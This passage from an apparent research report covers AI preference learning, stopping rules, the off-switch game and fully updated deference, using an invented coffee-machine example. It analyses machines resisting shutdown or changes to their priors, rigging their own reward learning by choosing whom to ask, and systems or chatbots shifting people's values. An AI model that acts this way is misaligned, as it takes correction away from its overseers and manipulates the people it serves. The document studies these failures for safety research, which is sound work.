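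A robot doesn't always need to know which candidate is right. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a robot that puts groceries in a fridge after seeing the owner do it twice. The owner may have put the apples on the top shelf because fruit belongs there, or because that was where there was space. The ideal rule, according to Wang and colleagues, is to keep asking until there is a plan ξ for which

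R(ξ, θ) = 1 for every remaining preference θ

where R is the share of objects that the plan puts in the right place according to θ. If there are no apples to put away today, the robot can stop without finding out why they were on the top shelf. This *agreement rule* is a practical version of the test for harmless doubt, and it doesn't use any probabilities.

Nobody can list every possible preference, so the working robot approximates the rule. A language model proposes five preferences that fit the demonstrations, and each starts with a probability of 0.2. The robot calculates how much worse each plan does than the best plan for each preference, then averages these shortfalls using the probabilities as weights. It stops when some plan has an average shortfall of at most 0.07. If one of the five preferences is correct and the answers never lower its probability below 0.2, the plan's shortfall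 under that preference can't exceed 0.07/0.2 = 0.35. The guarantee therefore still allows the robot to misplace about a third of the groceries, and somewhat more if its planner is imperfect.

In 100 test cases, with a language model simulating the owner, the robot found an adequate preference 58 times and asked 2.15 questions on average. Summarising the demonstrations without asking any questions found one 35 times. In 11 of the 42 failures, the true preference was not among the five candidates, so no question could have led the robot to it. In another nine, the simulated owner gave a wrong answer. For the more complicated preferences, a stricter threshold led to more questions and lower accuracy, because each extra question was another chance for a mistake.

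### Newer rules and their guarantees

Bajgar and colleagues use a standard equivalent to the regret rule, which is that regret should be at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They also prove that a robot can expect to meet it after a finite number of demonstrations if it chooses where to ask for them. Their proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be some state in which the robot's action has a real chance of being a serious mistake.
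2. A person for whom that action is a mistake would behave differently there from a person for whom it is best, so watching her in that state brings at least a certain amount of information.
3. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that much information forever.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the smallest gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations. This bound is very loose. For a world with three states and two actions in each, with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 700,000. In a simulation on a grid of 100 squares, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, one version of the method met the standard within 50 demonstrations.

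Where the robot asks for demonstrations matters a great deal. An earlier method asked wherever the person's actions were hardest to predict. In one of the test worlds, this was a jail with no escape. All actions there were equally good, so the person chose at random, and the robot kept asking for demonstrations there without learning anything.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, apply a similar rule to software that helps people choose between options. The user compares two options at a time and says how many times better one is than the other. The program calculates the probability that each rival is better than the current leader by more than some tolerance, such as 5 percent. It stops asking for comparisons when these probabilities add up to at most 10 percent.

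One of their examples has seven drinks, with 21 possible comparisons, and the program sets the tolerance at zero. After six answers, water leads and the total is 35 percent. The program asks the user to compare water with tea and then with beer, and water wins both times. The total falls to 5 percent, so the program recommends water after eight comparisons.

In simulations with a tolerance of 5 percent and a limit on the number of questions, this rule cut the questions asked after the initial set by 11 to 36 percent. When it stopped the program before the limit, the recommended option was more than 5 percent worse than the best in at most 9.5 percent of cases, just within the permitted 10 percent. But this result depended on a cautious assumption about how noisy people's answers are. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek started the program with a more optimistic assumption, the error rate in the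 noisiest cases rose above 17 percent, while the program still calculated that it was at most 10 percent.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) sets a stricter goal for the comparisons used to train language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must correctly predict which answer people prefer in every pair. It concentrates on near-ties, since it can already predict the pairs with a clear winner. Zhao and Jun assume there are no exact ties, because no amount of data would reveal a winner in one. A stopping rule with a tolerance avoids this problem by accepting either option when the two are about equally good.

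### What unlimited data do to beliefs

All the rules except the ideal version of the agreement rule depend on the learner's probabilities, so it is important to know where those probabilities end up when the evidence leaves something open. Statisticians separate the unknowns into a part φ that the data can reveal and a part λ that they can't. The posterior then splits in two:

P(φ, λ | D) = P(φ | D) × P(λ | φ)

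With enough data, the first factor concentrates around the true φ. The second doesn't contain D, so it keeps its prior value. For the coffee drinker, φ is how often she drinks coffee and λ is whether W or C is true. Jiang credits Poirier and Gustafson with describing this behaviour, and Moon and Schorfheide with proving it rigorously.

In ordinary statistics, collecting four times as much data roughly halves the uncertainty, but when values are not identified, the uncertainty stops shrinking. In one case from *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015), the posterior ends up spread evenly over an interval that never narrows.

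A rule that requires 95 percent confidence can therefore exclude values that fit the data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that the most probable part of the posterior leaves out some of these values, even in very large samples. With a flat prior in the earlier example of reported ages, a range with 95 percent of the probability would leave out a twentieth of the interval from 40 to 41, although nothing in the data counts against that part. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the full set of values that fit, along with information about the prior inside it. The regret rule at α = 0.95 has the same problem, because it can ignore up to 5 percent of the probability even if that 5 percent comes entirely from the prior.

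The prior may still be useful. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) considers a drug trial in which some people never take the drug, some always take it, and the rest do as they are told. The trial can't show how the drug would affect the people who refuse it. If 60 percent do as they are told, the average effect could lie anywhere in a range 0.4 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1, however many people take part. Gustafson compared ways of spreading probability over such ranges and found that using the prior properly typically gave the true effect about 15 percent more probability density than cutting the prior off at both ends of the range.

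But Gustafson drew the true effects in this test from the same prior. The machine's 0.7 would be useful in the same way if 70 percent of the people who behave like the coffee drinker really wanted their coffee. Nobody could check that by counting them, since by assumption those who want it and those who don't behave exactly alike.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) finds that when analysts give an assumption some probability of being true, the data may never fully support or refute it. The same happens in the earlier example where the designers start W at 0.6 and give the craving an even chance of being real. Watching the woman raises the probability that she has no craving from 0.5 to 0.6, and it stays there.

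A learner can at least find out exactly what the evidence leaves open. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) estimates the set of remaining candidates and proves that the posterior converges to the right set if the model is correct. This kind of learning can be finished, and for the coffee drinker it is finished from the start, because the set contains W and C and always will.

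### The coffee drinker under each rule

None of these papers tests its rule on someone whose behaviour fits two candidates that call for opposite actions. The calculations below apply the published formulas to the invented coffee drinker, and both the calculations and the conclusions are this report's own. As before, the machine gives W a probability of 0.7 and C 0.3, and she drinks coffee every morning. Regret is in points per year, and ε is 5.

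| Rule | When the machine stops | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged for 3 mornings | After 3 mornings | The prior |
| Best question costs more than it brings | Before the first question | The prior |
| Regret rule, α = 0.7 | Before the first morning | The prior |
| Regret rule, α = 0.95 | Never | The prior |
| One action is best under every candidate | Never | W and C disagree |
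| Regret rule, α = 0.95, no cravings in the model | After 2 mornings | The assumption |

The unchanged-policy rule stops the machine quickly because no observation could change its policy. If the designers had started W at 0.6, the machine would have stopped just as quickly but served coffee on request instead.

The cost rule gives the same result for a different reason. W and C predict the same answer to every question, so no answer can help tell them apart, and asking has no benefit to offset even the smallest cost. The machine is right to stop by this rule, but it is still uncertain between W and C, and someone who sees only that it has stopped asking might think the uncertainty is resolved. The rule also covers only questions the machine can ask now, not new kinds of evidence that might turn up later.

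Under the regret rule, the machine prefers to guarantee the coffee, which has a regret of 0 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. Watching the woman doesn't change these probabilities, so the rule only compares α with the 0.7 that the designers typed in. At α = 0.7, the machine passes before it has seen her at all. (A machine that estimated the probabilities from a sample would need α to be slightly below 0.7.) At α = 0.95, it never passes unless the woman accepts an ε of 12. It could then pass by serving coffee on request, which has a regret of 4 under W and 12 under C, but she would have agreed in advance to a large loss if C is true.

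The agreement rule is the only one that detects the problem without using the prior. Guaranteeing the coffee is best under W and removing it is best under C, so no action is best under both. The working version in APRICOT does use the prior, because it averages over the candidates. If we rescale the points so that −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, guaranteeing the coffee has an average shortfall of 0.3 × 20/30 = 0.2. This is above the threshold of 0.07, so the machine keeps asking. If the designers had given W a prior probability of 0.9, the shortfall would have been 0.067 and the machine would have stopped at once.

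In the last row, the machine assumes that the woman is noisily rational and has no cravings. As in the earlier example of a misspecified model, each morning with coffee multiplies the odds of W by about 7.4. The probability of W rises from 0.7 to 0.945 after one morning and 0.992 after two, so the machine stops on the second morning and guarantees the coffee. From its records, this looks like a successful use of the regret rule, because the evidence it gathered removed nearly all of its uncertainty. But if C is true, the guarantee leaves her 20 points a year worse off.

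When candidates that fit all the evidence call for different actions, then, a machine with one of these rules stops because of its prior, never stops, or stops because of an assumption. Bajgar and colleagues prove that a robot can expect to reach low regret in a finite number of demonstrations, but the second step of their proof requires a person for whom the robot's action is a mistake to behave differently from a person for whom it is best. That is true if both are Boltzmann-rational and the robot knows β. It is false for W and C, which predict the same behaviour although the best action under one is a serious mistake under the other. The guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as the last row of the table.

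Engineers can check for some of this. If a machine passes its stopping rule before receiving any data, it is relying on its prior. If it passes only after a lot of data, they can run it again with a different prior and see whether the two versions converge as more data come in. Detecting a harmful assumption is harder, because the engineers have to think of the alternative first. For example, two versions with no cravings in their models would soon converge on W, whatever probabilities they started with.

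### When the remaining candidates agree

These problems disappear when all the remaining candidates recommend the same action. If the machine only has to choose between the clean cup and the dirty one, it satisfies the agreement rule immediately and the regret rule at any α.

The same applies when the learner knows the person's planner and stays in the environment where it learned, because the remaining candidate reward functions then share the same best policies. The guarantee from Bajgar and colleagues can therefore hold even though the reward function remains unidentified.

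The rules also work as intended when the evidence can separate the candidates. Suppose again that W predicts coffee every day and C predicts that she skips one morning in ten. If she never skips, the regret rule at α = 0.95 stops the machine after 20 mornings, when the probability of W has reached 0.95. The unchanged-policy rule still stops it after three, when that probability is only 0.76. The regret rule is clearly better here, which fits the results of Trinh and colleagues.

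The cost rule could do worse than either. The first morning brings about 0.054 bits of information, so if the rule subtracts 0.06 bits for each morning of watching, the machine stops before it starts. Measured in bits, this is correct, since 20 mornings would subtract 1.2 bits, more than the 0.88 bits of the machine's entire doubt. But the rule leaves out the value to her of the machine knowing whether she wants the coffee, which is an average of 6 points a year.

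Applying a stopping rule to each decision separately makes more sense than applying it to the learner as a whole, because a machine may be able to stop learning for the choice of cup but not for the choice of whether to guarantee the coffee.

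## What a learner does with the doubt it cannot remove

The coffee machine will never learn whether W or C is true, so it has to act without knowing. This might seem good for safety, because a machine that may be wrong about a person's wishes has a reason to let that person correct it. That is one reason for Stuart Russell's second principle, which says that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people change it or switch it off.

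### Why doubt might keep a machine correctable

The usual setting for this idea is the *assistance game*. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which defines it, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim. For years, researchers mostly solved games with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

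*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this setting to study shutdown. A machine is considering an action. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A machine that is off receives a reward of 0.

Suppose the coffee machine is considering whether to guarantee the woman's coffee. For now, W and C need not predict the same behaviour. She knows which account is true, and she allows the guarantee only if it would be good for her.

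| What the machine does | Worth if W (0.7) | Worth if C (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 points more than acting, because she stops the machine in exactly the cases where it would have harmed her. If U is the worth of the action, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

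Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

which here is the smaller of 7 and 3. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the machine were certain of W, waiting and acting would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

This assumes that she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability q, whichever account is true. Waiting is then worth

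0.7 × 10(1 − q) − 0.3 × 10q = 7 − 10q

and this beats 4 only if q is below 0.3. In other words, the machine waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it gave W a probability of 0.95, it would stop waiting for her once she erred more than one time in twenty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful to the person it serves, so designers can't rely on adding as much doubt as they like.

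### Where the off-switch result fails

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests how much the result depends on its assumptions. In its example, a cook compares risotto recipes but can't always tell similar ones apart. A robot learns from her comparisons, then decides whether to make a new recipe, do nothing or ask her first. With such a cook, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her tastes.

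In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person is perfectly rational, but she and the machine know different things. She wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine has code to delete them, and only the machine knows which version the code works with. Each combination is equally likely.

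| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the best she can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best plan for both of them, the machine sometimes acts without asking, even though she is rational and it shares her goals.

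Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is among the best plans if the machine knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. When the machine does know something relevant that the person doesn't, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can counterintuitively mean that the best plan is to ask less. This is worrying because a very capable machine would probably know a great deal that its users don't.

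Repeating the game can also lead the machine to ignore an order to switch off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) extends the game to 100 rounds. If the person tells the machine to switch off in the first round, it stays on because it has 99 more chances to find something she would like. Adding a third answer, "wait", removes this incentive, because she can then reject one plan without rejecting all the later ones. The machine may still act without asking when asking would take too much of her attention, as it would if a household robot needed permission to pick up each mug.

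*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the conditions that the original result needs. The machine's uncertainty must be well calibrated, it must treat the person's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of what she wants, and it must be unable to get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already admitted the last condition. If other sources exist, a machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and only then decide what to do.

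### Fully updated deference

That possibility is the basis of the best-known objection to the approach, the *problem of fully updated deference*. The article *updated deference* describes the problem in general terms, and the coffee machine example can illustrate it with numbers. The woman still knows which account is true, and her behaviour still reflects it.

1. Asking her is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 4, so if these were the only options, the machine would ask.
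2. The machine can also learn by watching her. Once it knows the truth, it can guarantee the coffee under W or remove it under C, and either is worth 10. It can't do this if she has switched it off. Staying on, watching and then acting is therefore worth 10, minus whatever the delay costs.
3. The machine can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown before it has learned anything.
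4. Eventually it expects no more evidence worth collecting. If any doubt is left, it averages over the remaining candidates.
5. An average with fixed weights is itself a single reward function, so the machine now behaves like one that never had any doubt.

The second step is that a machine can learn from a person without obeying her. If she tries to switch it off, it can treat the attempt as evidence about what she wants and still stop her. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people tell it that it still has something to learn from them, it asks what their favourite colour is, they answer red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

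The last step is simple algebra. Write G_W(π) for the return of a policy π if W is true, and G_C(π) for its return if C is true. A return is a sum of rewards, so averaging two returns gives the same result as averaging the rewards first:

0.7 × G_W(π) + 0.3 × G_C(π) = G_M(π), where M = 0.7W + 0.3C

The machine ranks every policy exactly as a machine certain of M would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as well known, and point out that it holds only when the machine can't learn more about the reward. A machine is therefore cautious because it might learn more, and even a very uncertain machine may have no chance to do so.

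### Permanent doubt and the coffee drinker

Partial identifiability seems to offer a way out. The second step requires the machine to learn the truth by watching, and the original coffee machine can't, because W and C predict the same behaviour. A machine whose doubt never ends might defer forever.

*Updated deference* rejects this rescue. The machine has a reason to defer only if it believes that what the woman does depends on what is good for her. But then it can learn what is good for her by watching her. If her behaviour reveals nothing about what is good for her, neither do her orders, and the machine has no reason to follow them.

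With the stipulation restored, suppose she has a 30 percent chance of objecting to the guarantee under both accounts. An objection then leaves the probability of W at 0.7. Acting at once is worth 4, while asking her first is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she lets the plan go ahead seven times in ten and her answer is unrelated to whether the plan is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for a person whose choice is unrelated to the worth of the action. The machine then treats her switching it off much like a random accident.

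An informative objection would have changed the machine's plan. If she objected 30 percent of the time under C and 10 percent of the time under W, her objection would lower the probability of W from 0.7 to about 0.44. Guaranteeing the coffee would then average −1.25, and serving it on request would average 1.5.

Without such evidence, the machine has only the averages from the first coffee table, which were 4 for guaranteeing the coffee, 3.6 for serving it on request and −11 for removing it. If we replaced W, C and the probabilities in its program with those three numbers as its reward function, it would treat her the same way.

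The machine also has a reason to protect the 0.7. Suppose the designers decide it was a poor guess and want to lower it to 0.3. The machine can calculate that, with the new number, it would remove the coffee. By its present weights, removing the coffee is worth −11 points a year and the guarantee is worth 4, so it expects the correction to leave the woman 15 points a year worse off. *Updated deference* makes the general point that a machine that would resist changes to a fixed reward function has the same reason to resist changes to the prior and the rules from which it derives a reward function.

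Provisional values can become permanent in this way even if the machine never does anything irreversible to the world around it. The designers chose 0.7 as a starting point that evidence would revise, but no evidence could, and the machine now has a reason to stop the designers from revising it themselves.

### Is the problem only a bad prior?

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell objected that the paperclip machine could only become certain of something so absurd if its designers had given zero probability to every reward function except the ones about paperclips. With a broad prior, a machine that could still learn would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell added that a small error need not be a disaster, because people who received at least 99.9 percent of what a perfect machine could give them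 would probably still do far better than they could on their own.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to end up with an average far from what people value. The essay concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

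A defender of Russell's position can extend the point about the prior. If the true reward function is among the candidates and the evidence eventually singles it out, then a machine that resisted shutdown in order to learn would be right to do so by the person's own standards. Rohin Shah similarly thinks that, if the other obstacles disappeared, it would be fine for a machine to maximise average reward over a good distribution of reward functions, even though it would prevent people from switching it off. Such a machine would be aligned with people but not corrigible.

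This reply answers the paperclip example but not the coffee example. The coffee machine's prior includes the truth, whichever account is true, but the evidence never favours the true account over the other. A prior that includes the truth is therefore not enough, because the evidence must also be able to distinguish the truth from any false candidate that calls for a different action. The loss isn't small either, since the woman gets −10 a year when she could have had 10.

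The defenders are right when the remaining candidate reward functions agree on what to do, as they do when the learner knows the person's planner and stays in the same environment. Nobody needs to correct a machine that is doing the right thing, even if it is unsure which reward function is correct. Many tasks don't even require certainty about the best policy. A household robot doesn't have to find the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

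Christiano, who doubted that unlimited data would solve goal inference, considers fully updated deference a good argument about the long run. Some researchers hoped that uncertainty would keep machines correctable, so that designers wouldn't need to find a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited evidence. Christiano thinks designers would still need one, because once the evidence runs out, the result depends on the procedure. Uncertainty could still be useful in the meantime if machines are far from running out of evidence.

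It seems that a machine can learn plenty from her objections for most of its early use, but that no evidence it could gather would settle some questions, including whether to guarantee the coffee.

### Repairing the model, or separating obedience from doubt

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality does little harm by itself, as long as the machine knows exactly how the person is irrational. On this view, the trouble comes from a wrong model of how values produce behaviour, or from a bad prior over values. Someone replied that nobody could make such a model exactly right, so it might be better for the machine to stay uncertain between several models. That would prevent the false confidence of the learner that left out cravings. But W and C are already two models of the same woman, and staying uncertain between them produced the fixed average.

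*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out features that matter to the person, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. The paper suggests making the model too complex rather than too simple, so that the robot errs towards obedience.

A machine could also treat a surprising objection as a sign that its list of candidates is incomplete. If she reached for the switch in terror, and the chance of that was one in a billion under every candidate, it would make sense for the machine to look for a candidate it had missed. This could help a machine recover from a bad prior. It wouldn't help with the coffee, because W and C both predict that she sometimes objects.

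*Updated deference* looks for a deeper repair, a machine that believes its own reasoning about values will come out wrong however much evidence it collects, and that people will do better without it. But a machine able to represent this belief would normally use it to improve its reasoning, and then trust the improved version. The article compares this to the puzzle Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the fatal one. Nobody has turned this resemblance into a working design.

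*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* gives a related warning. Designers would need to guarantee that a machine doesn't lose its belief that it may be flawed as it learns. If a machine consults an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. A toy prior that never updates on one point is easy to write, but it is much harder to build this into a machine that has to update on nearly everything else.

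One alternative is to design a machine whose obedience doesn't depend on doubt. Nayebi (2026) favours aiming for corrigibility directly, as a more neutral target than all of human morality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that a machine's preferences about outcomes should not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the reverse. If the coffee machine put "stop when she says stop" ahead of its averages, she could stop it whether it gave W a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Its designers would not need to know whether she wants coffee, but they would have to define "stop" and say who may give the order.

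### Best case, worst case or average

A machine can choose how to act without averaging over the reward functions it has not ruled out. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of acting when many reward functions fit the demonstrations and the machine must act in a new environment. A *best-case* method picks any one candidate and plans as if it were true. A *worst-case* method picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. An *average* method weights the candidates and minimises the average regret.

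The next table gives the coffee machine's regret for each action, if switching it off is again worth 0 under both accounts.

| Action | Regret if W | Regret if C | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee coffee for good | 0 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Serve it on request | 4 | 12 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Remove it for good | 30 | 0 | 30 | 21 |
| Switch off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A best-case machine guarantees the coffee or removes it, depending on which candidate its program finds first. Lazzati and Metelli call best-case methods overly optimistic and cite experiments in which these methods often fail to transfer. An average-case machine guarantees the coffee. A worst-case machine switches itself off, because every other action risks a larger regret.

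The worst-case machine has the appeal of ignoring the 0.7, which no evidence supports. It would also never fight for its survival over the coffee, but it achieves this by being useless to her. This fits Lazzati and Metelli's complaint that worst-case methods can be too conservative.

The worst-case choice also depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. If we add a third account, under which guaranteed coffee is worth 1,000 a year and everything else is worth nothing, every action except the guarantee risks a regret of 1,000. The worst-case machine therefore guarantees the coffee, however far-fetched that account is. Lazzati and Metelli point out that without some limit on the size of rewards, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and that it isn't clear what bias any particular limit introduces.

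Some researchers consider averaging over the possible reward functions the most reasonable compromise, but this requires a weight for each one. Designers who know nothing about the person commonly treat every reward function with rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral prior can favour some policies over others.

Suppose a woman walking to work can go straight to the office or stop at a café, where she chooses coffee or tea before going on to the office. Each of the four steps (going straight, setting out for the café, taking coffee and taking tea) has a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Before anyone has watched her, this prior implies a 62 percent chance that stopping at the café is best for her. The café has an advantage because she will take whichever drink she likes better, and the better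 of two random rewards tends to be above average. With ten drinks on the menu, the chance rises to about 80 percent. A machine with this prior would therefore steer her towards whatever offers more options, even with no evidence about her preferences.

A prior that is even over reward functions can be uneven over policies, so designers have to decide what to be neutral about. Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias toward some policies by giving equal prior weight to every policy the person might have shown. They acknowledge that this balance may not hold in another environment.

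Their method also uses the algebra behind fully updated deference. They prove that minimising average regret is the same as planning with the mean of the candidate reward functions, and they calculate that mean exactly. If the person plans perfectly, the mean in the situations the person visited is the earlier reward function, which gives 1 for doing what the person did and 0 for anything else. If the person follows the maximum-entropy model, the mean is again the logarithm of the policy.

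A machine that averages evenly in this way tends to repeat what the person did, as Lazzati and Metelli also observe. For the coffee drinker, that means coffee every morning, which suits her under W and harms her under C. The method can't account for that risk because it takes her planner as known, which rules out the possibility that her coffee is a mistake.

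## How provisional values become permanent, and how a stop can stay reversible

Provisional values are the values a learner acts on while its learning is supposed to be unfinished. The coffee machine's 0.7 can become permanent inside the machine, which has a reason to stop its designers from changing it, or through what the machine does to the world. Nobody can undo two of the machine's three actions. This hasn't mattered so far because each table compared single years and no new evidence appeared. It will matter once the evidence or the woman herself might change, and the machine can affect both.

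### Learners that gain by steering their own lessons

A machine that acts while it is still learning can often predict what it is about to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a machine gives equal probability to two accounts of what is right, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, who it has already worked out would answer "cake".

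If the agent asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it causes three deaths, which by those values are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. It can already predict the answer, but in this design only hearing the answer changes its values. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have had a strong incentive to ask someone to confirm that cake is right.

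A good learner of facts doesn't behave this way. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will put the chance of rain at 90 percent should already put it at 90 percent today. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, which he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every reward function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

The machine's probabilities may still change a lot when it hears an answer, but no action may change their average in advance. Under this rule, the machine would value cakes as soon as it knew what its programmer would say.

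The rule is too weak. Suppose the machine can make three of one option and only one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which, and it expects to be told that the harder one is right. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the machine obeys the rule. But asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it still avoids the question. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the machine might learn, such as which option is harder.

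*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if it ends up valuing banking, but only 1 if it ends up valuing medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father.

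They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where every step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and went straight to the banker's money. This was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the agent's own evenly split values, but −0.1 under the answer it had avoided hearing.

The original coffee machine has no incentive to favour either answer, because it would score 10 a year under either account once it was certain. But suppose removing the coffee were worth only 5 under C, and the designers had told the machine to treat the woman's next answer about coffee as final. If she would say yes before breakfast and no after dinner, the machine would gain 5 points a year by asking before breakfast, and its records would show that it had consulted her.

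Keeping the odds even doesn't prevent every trick. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip determines whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals, so that it will aim for its own side to lose. White's victory is still the goal half the time, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the machine swaps.

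A stricter standard is that the learning process should be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts the machine can't change. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one reveals what both think. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward function on what would have happened without the machine. A machine told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own and put it there. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the reward function people would have put there had they never switched it on.

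The drawback is that designers must fix the whole procedure in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine's values to stay provisional, because people's ability to correct the machine also gives it something to manipulate.

### Changing what the person wants

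In these examples the machine influences which answer it gets, but it could also influence what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions depend on their state of mind, which a machine's actions can alter. In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so he rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure 100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least that far ahead.

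A system that judges everything by Bob's first reward function leaves him alone only if it learned that function before he changed. If it learned the function afterwards, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist and pushes him back whenever he wavers, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same each time.

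A system that serves a person's first wishes can even cause the person to stop wanting those things. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his first reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

Making the system plan fewer steps ahead would prevent slow conversions like Bob's, but not clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such systems and find that each either risks influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have.

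That objective rules out everything useful the coffee machine could do. Suppose the woman could come to fit either W or C, and switching off counts as inaction. Guaranteeing the coffee or serving it on request is worse than switching off under C, and removing it is worse than switching off under W, so the objective allows only switching off.

We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical model can make the influence seem desirable. Bob's ratings could equally describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics.

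The machine's influence can also make a wrong guess look right. If C is true at the start but ten years of guaranteed coffee make the woman fond of it, anyone who then checks on the machine will find her satisfied with the coffee.

### What people do after talking to chatbots

Recent experiments suggest how far current systems can move people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgements, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were at 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with a neutral chatbot, which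 people found just as convincing.

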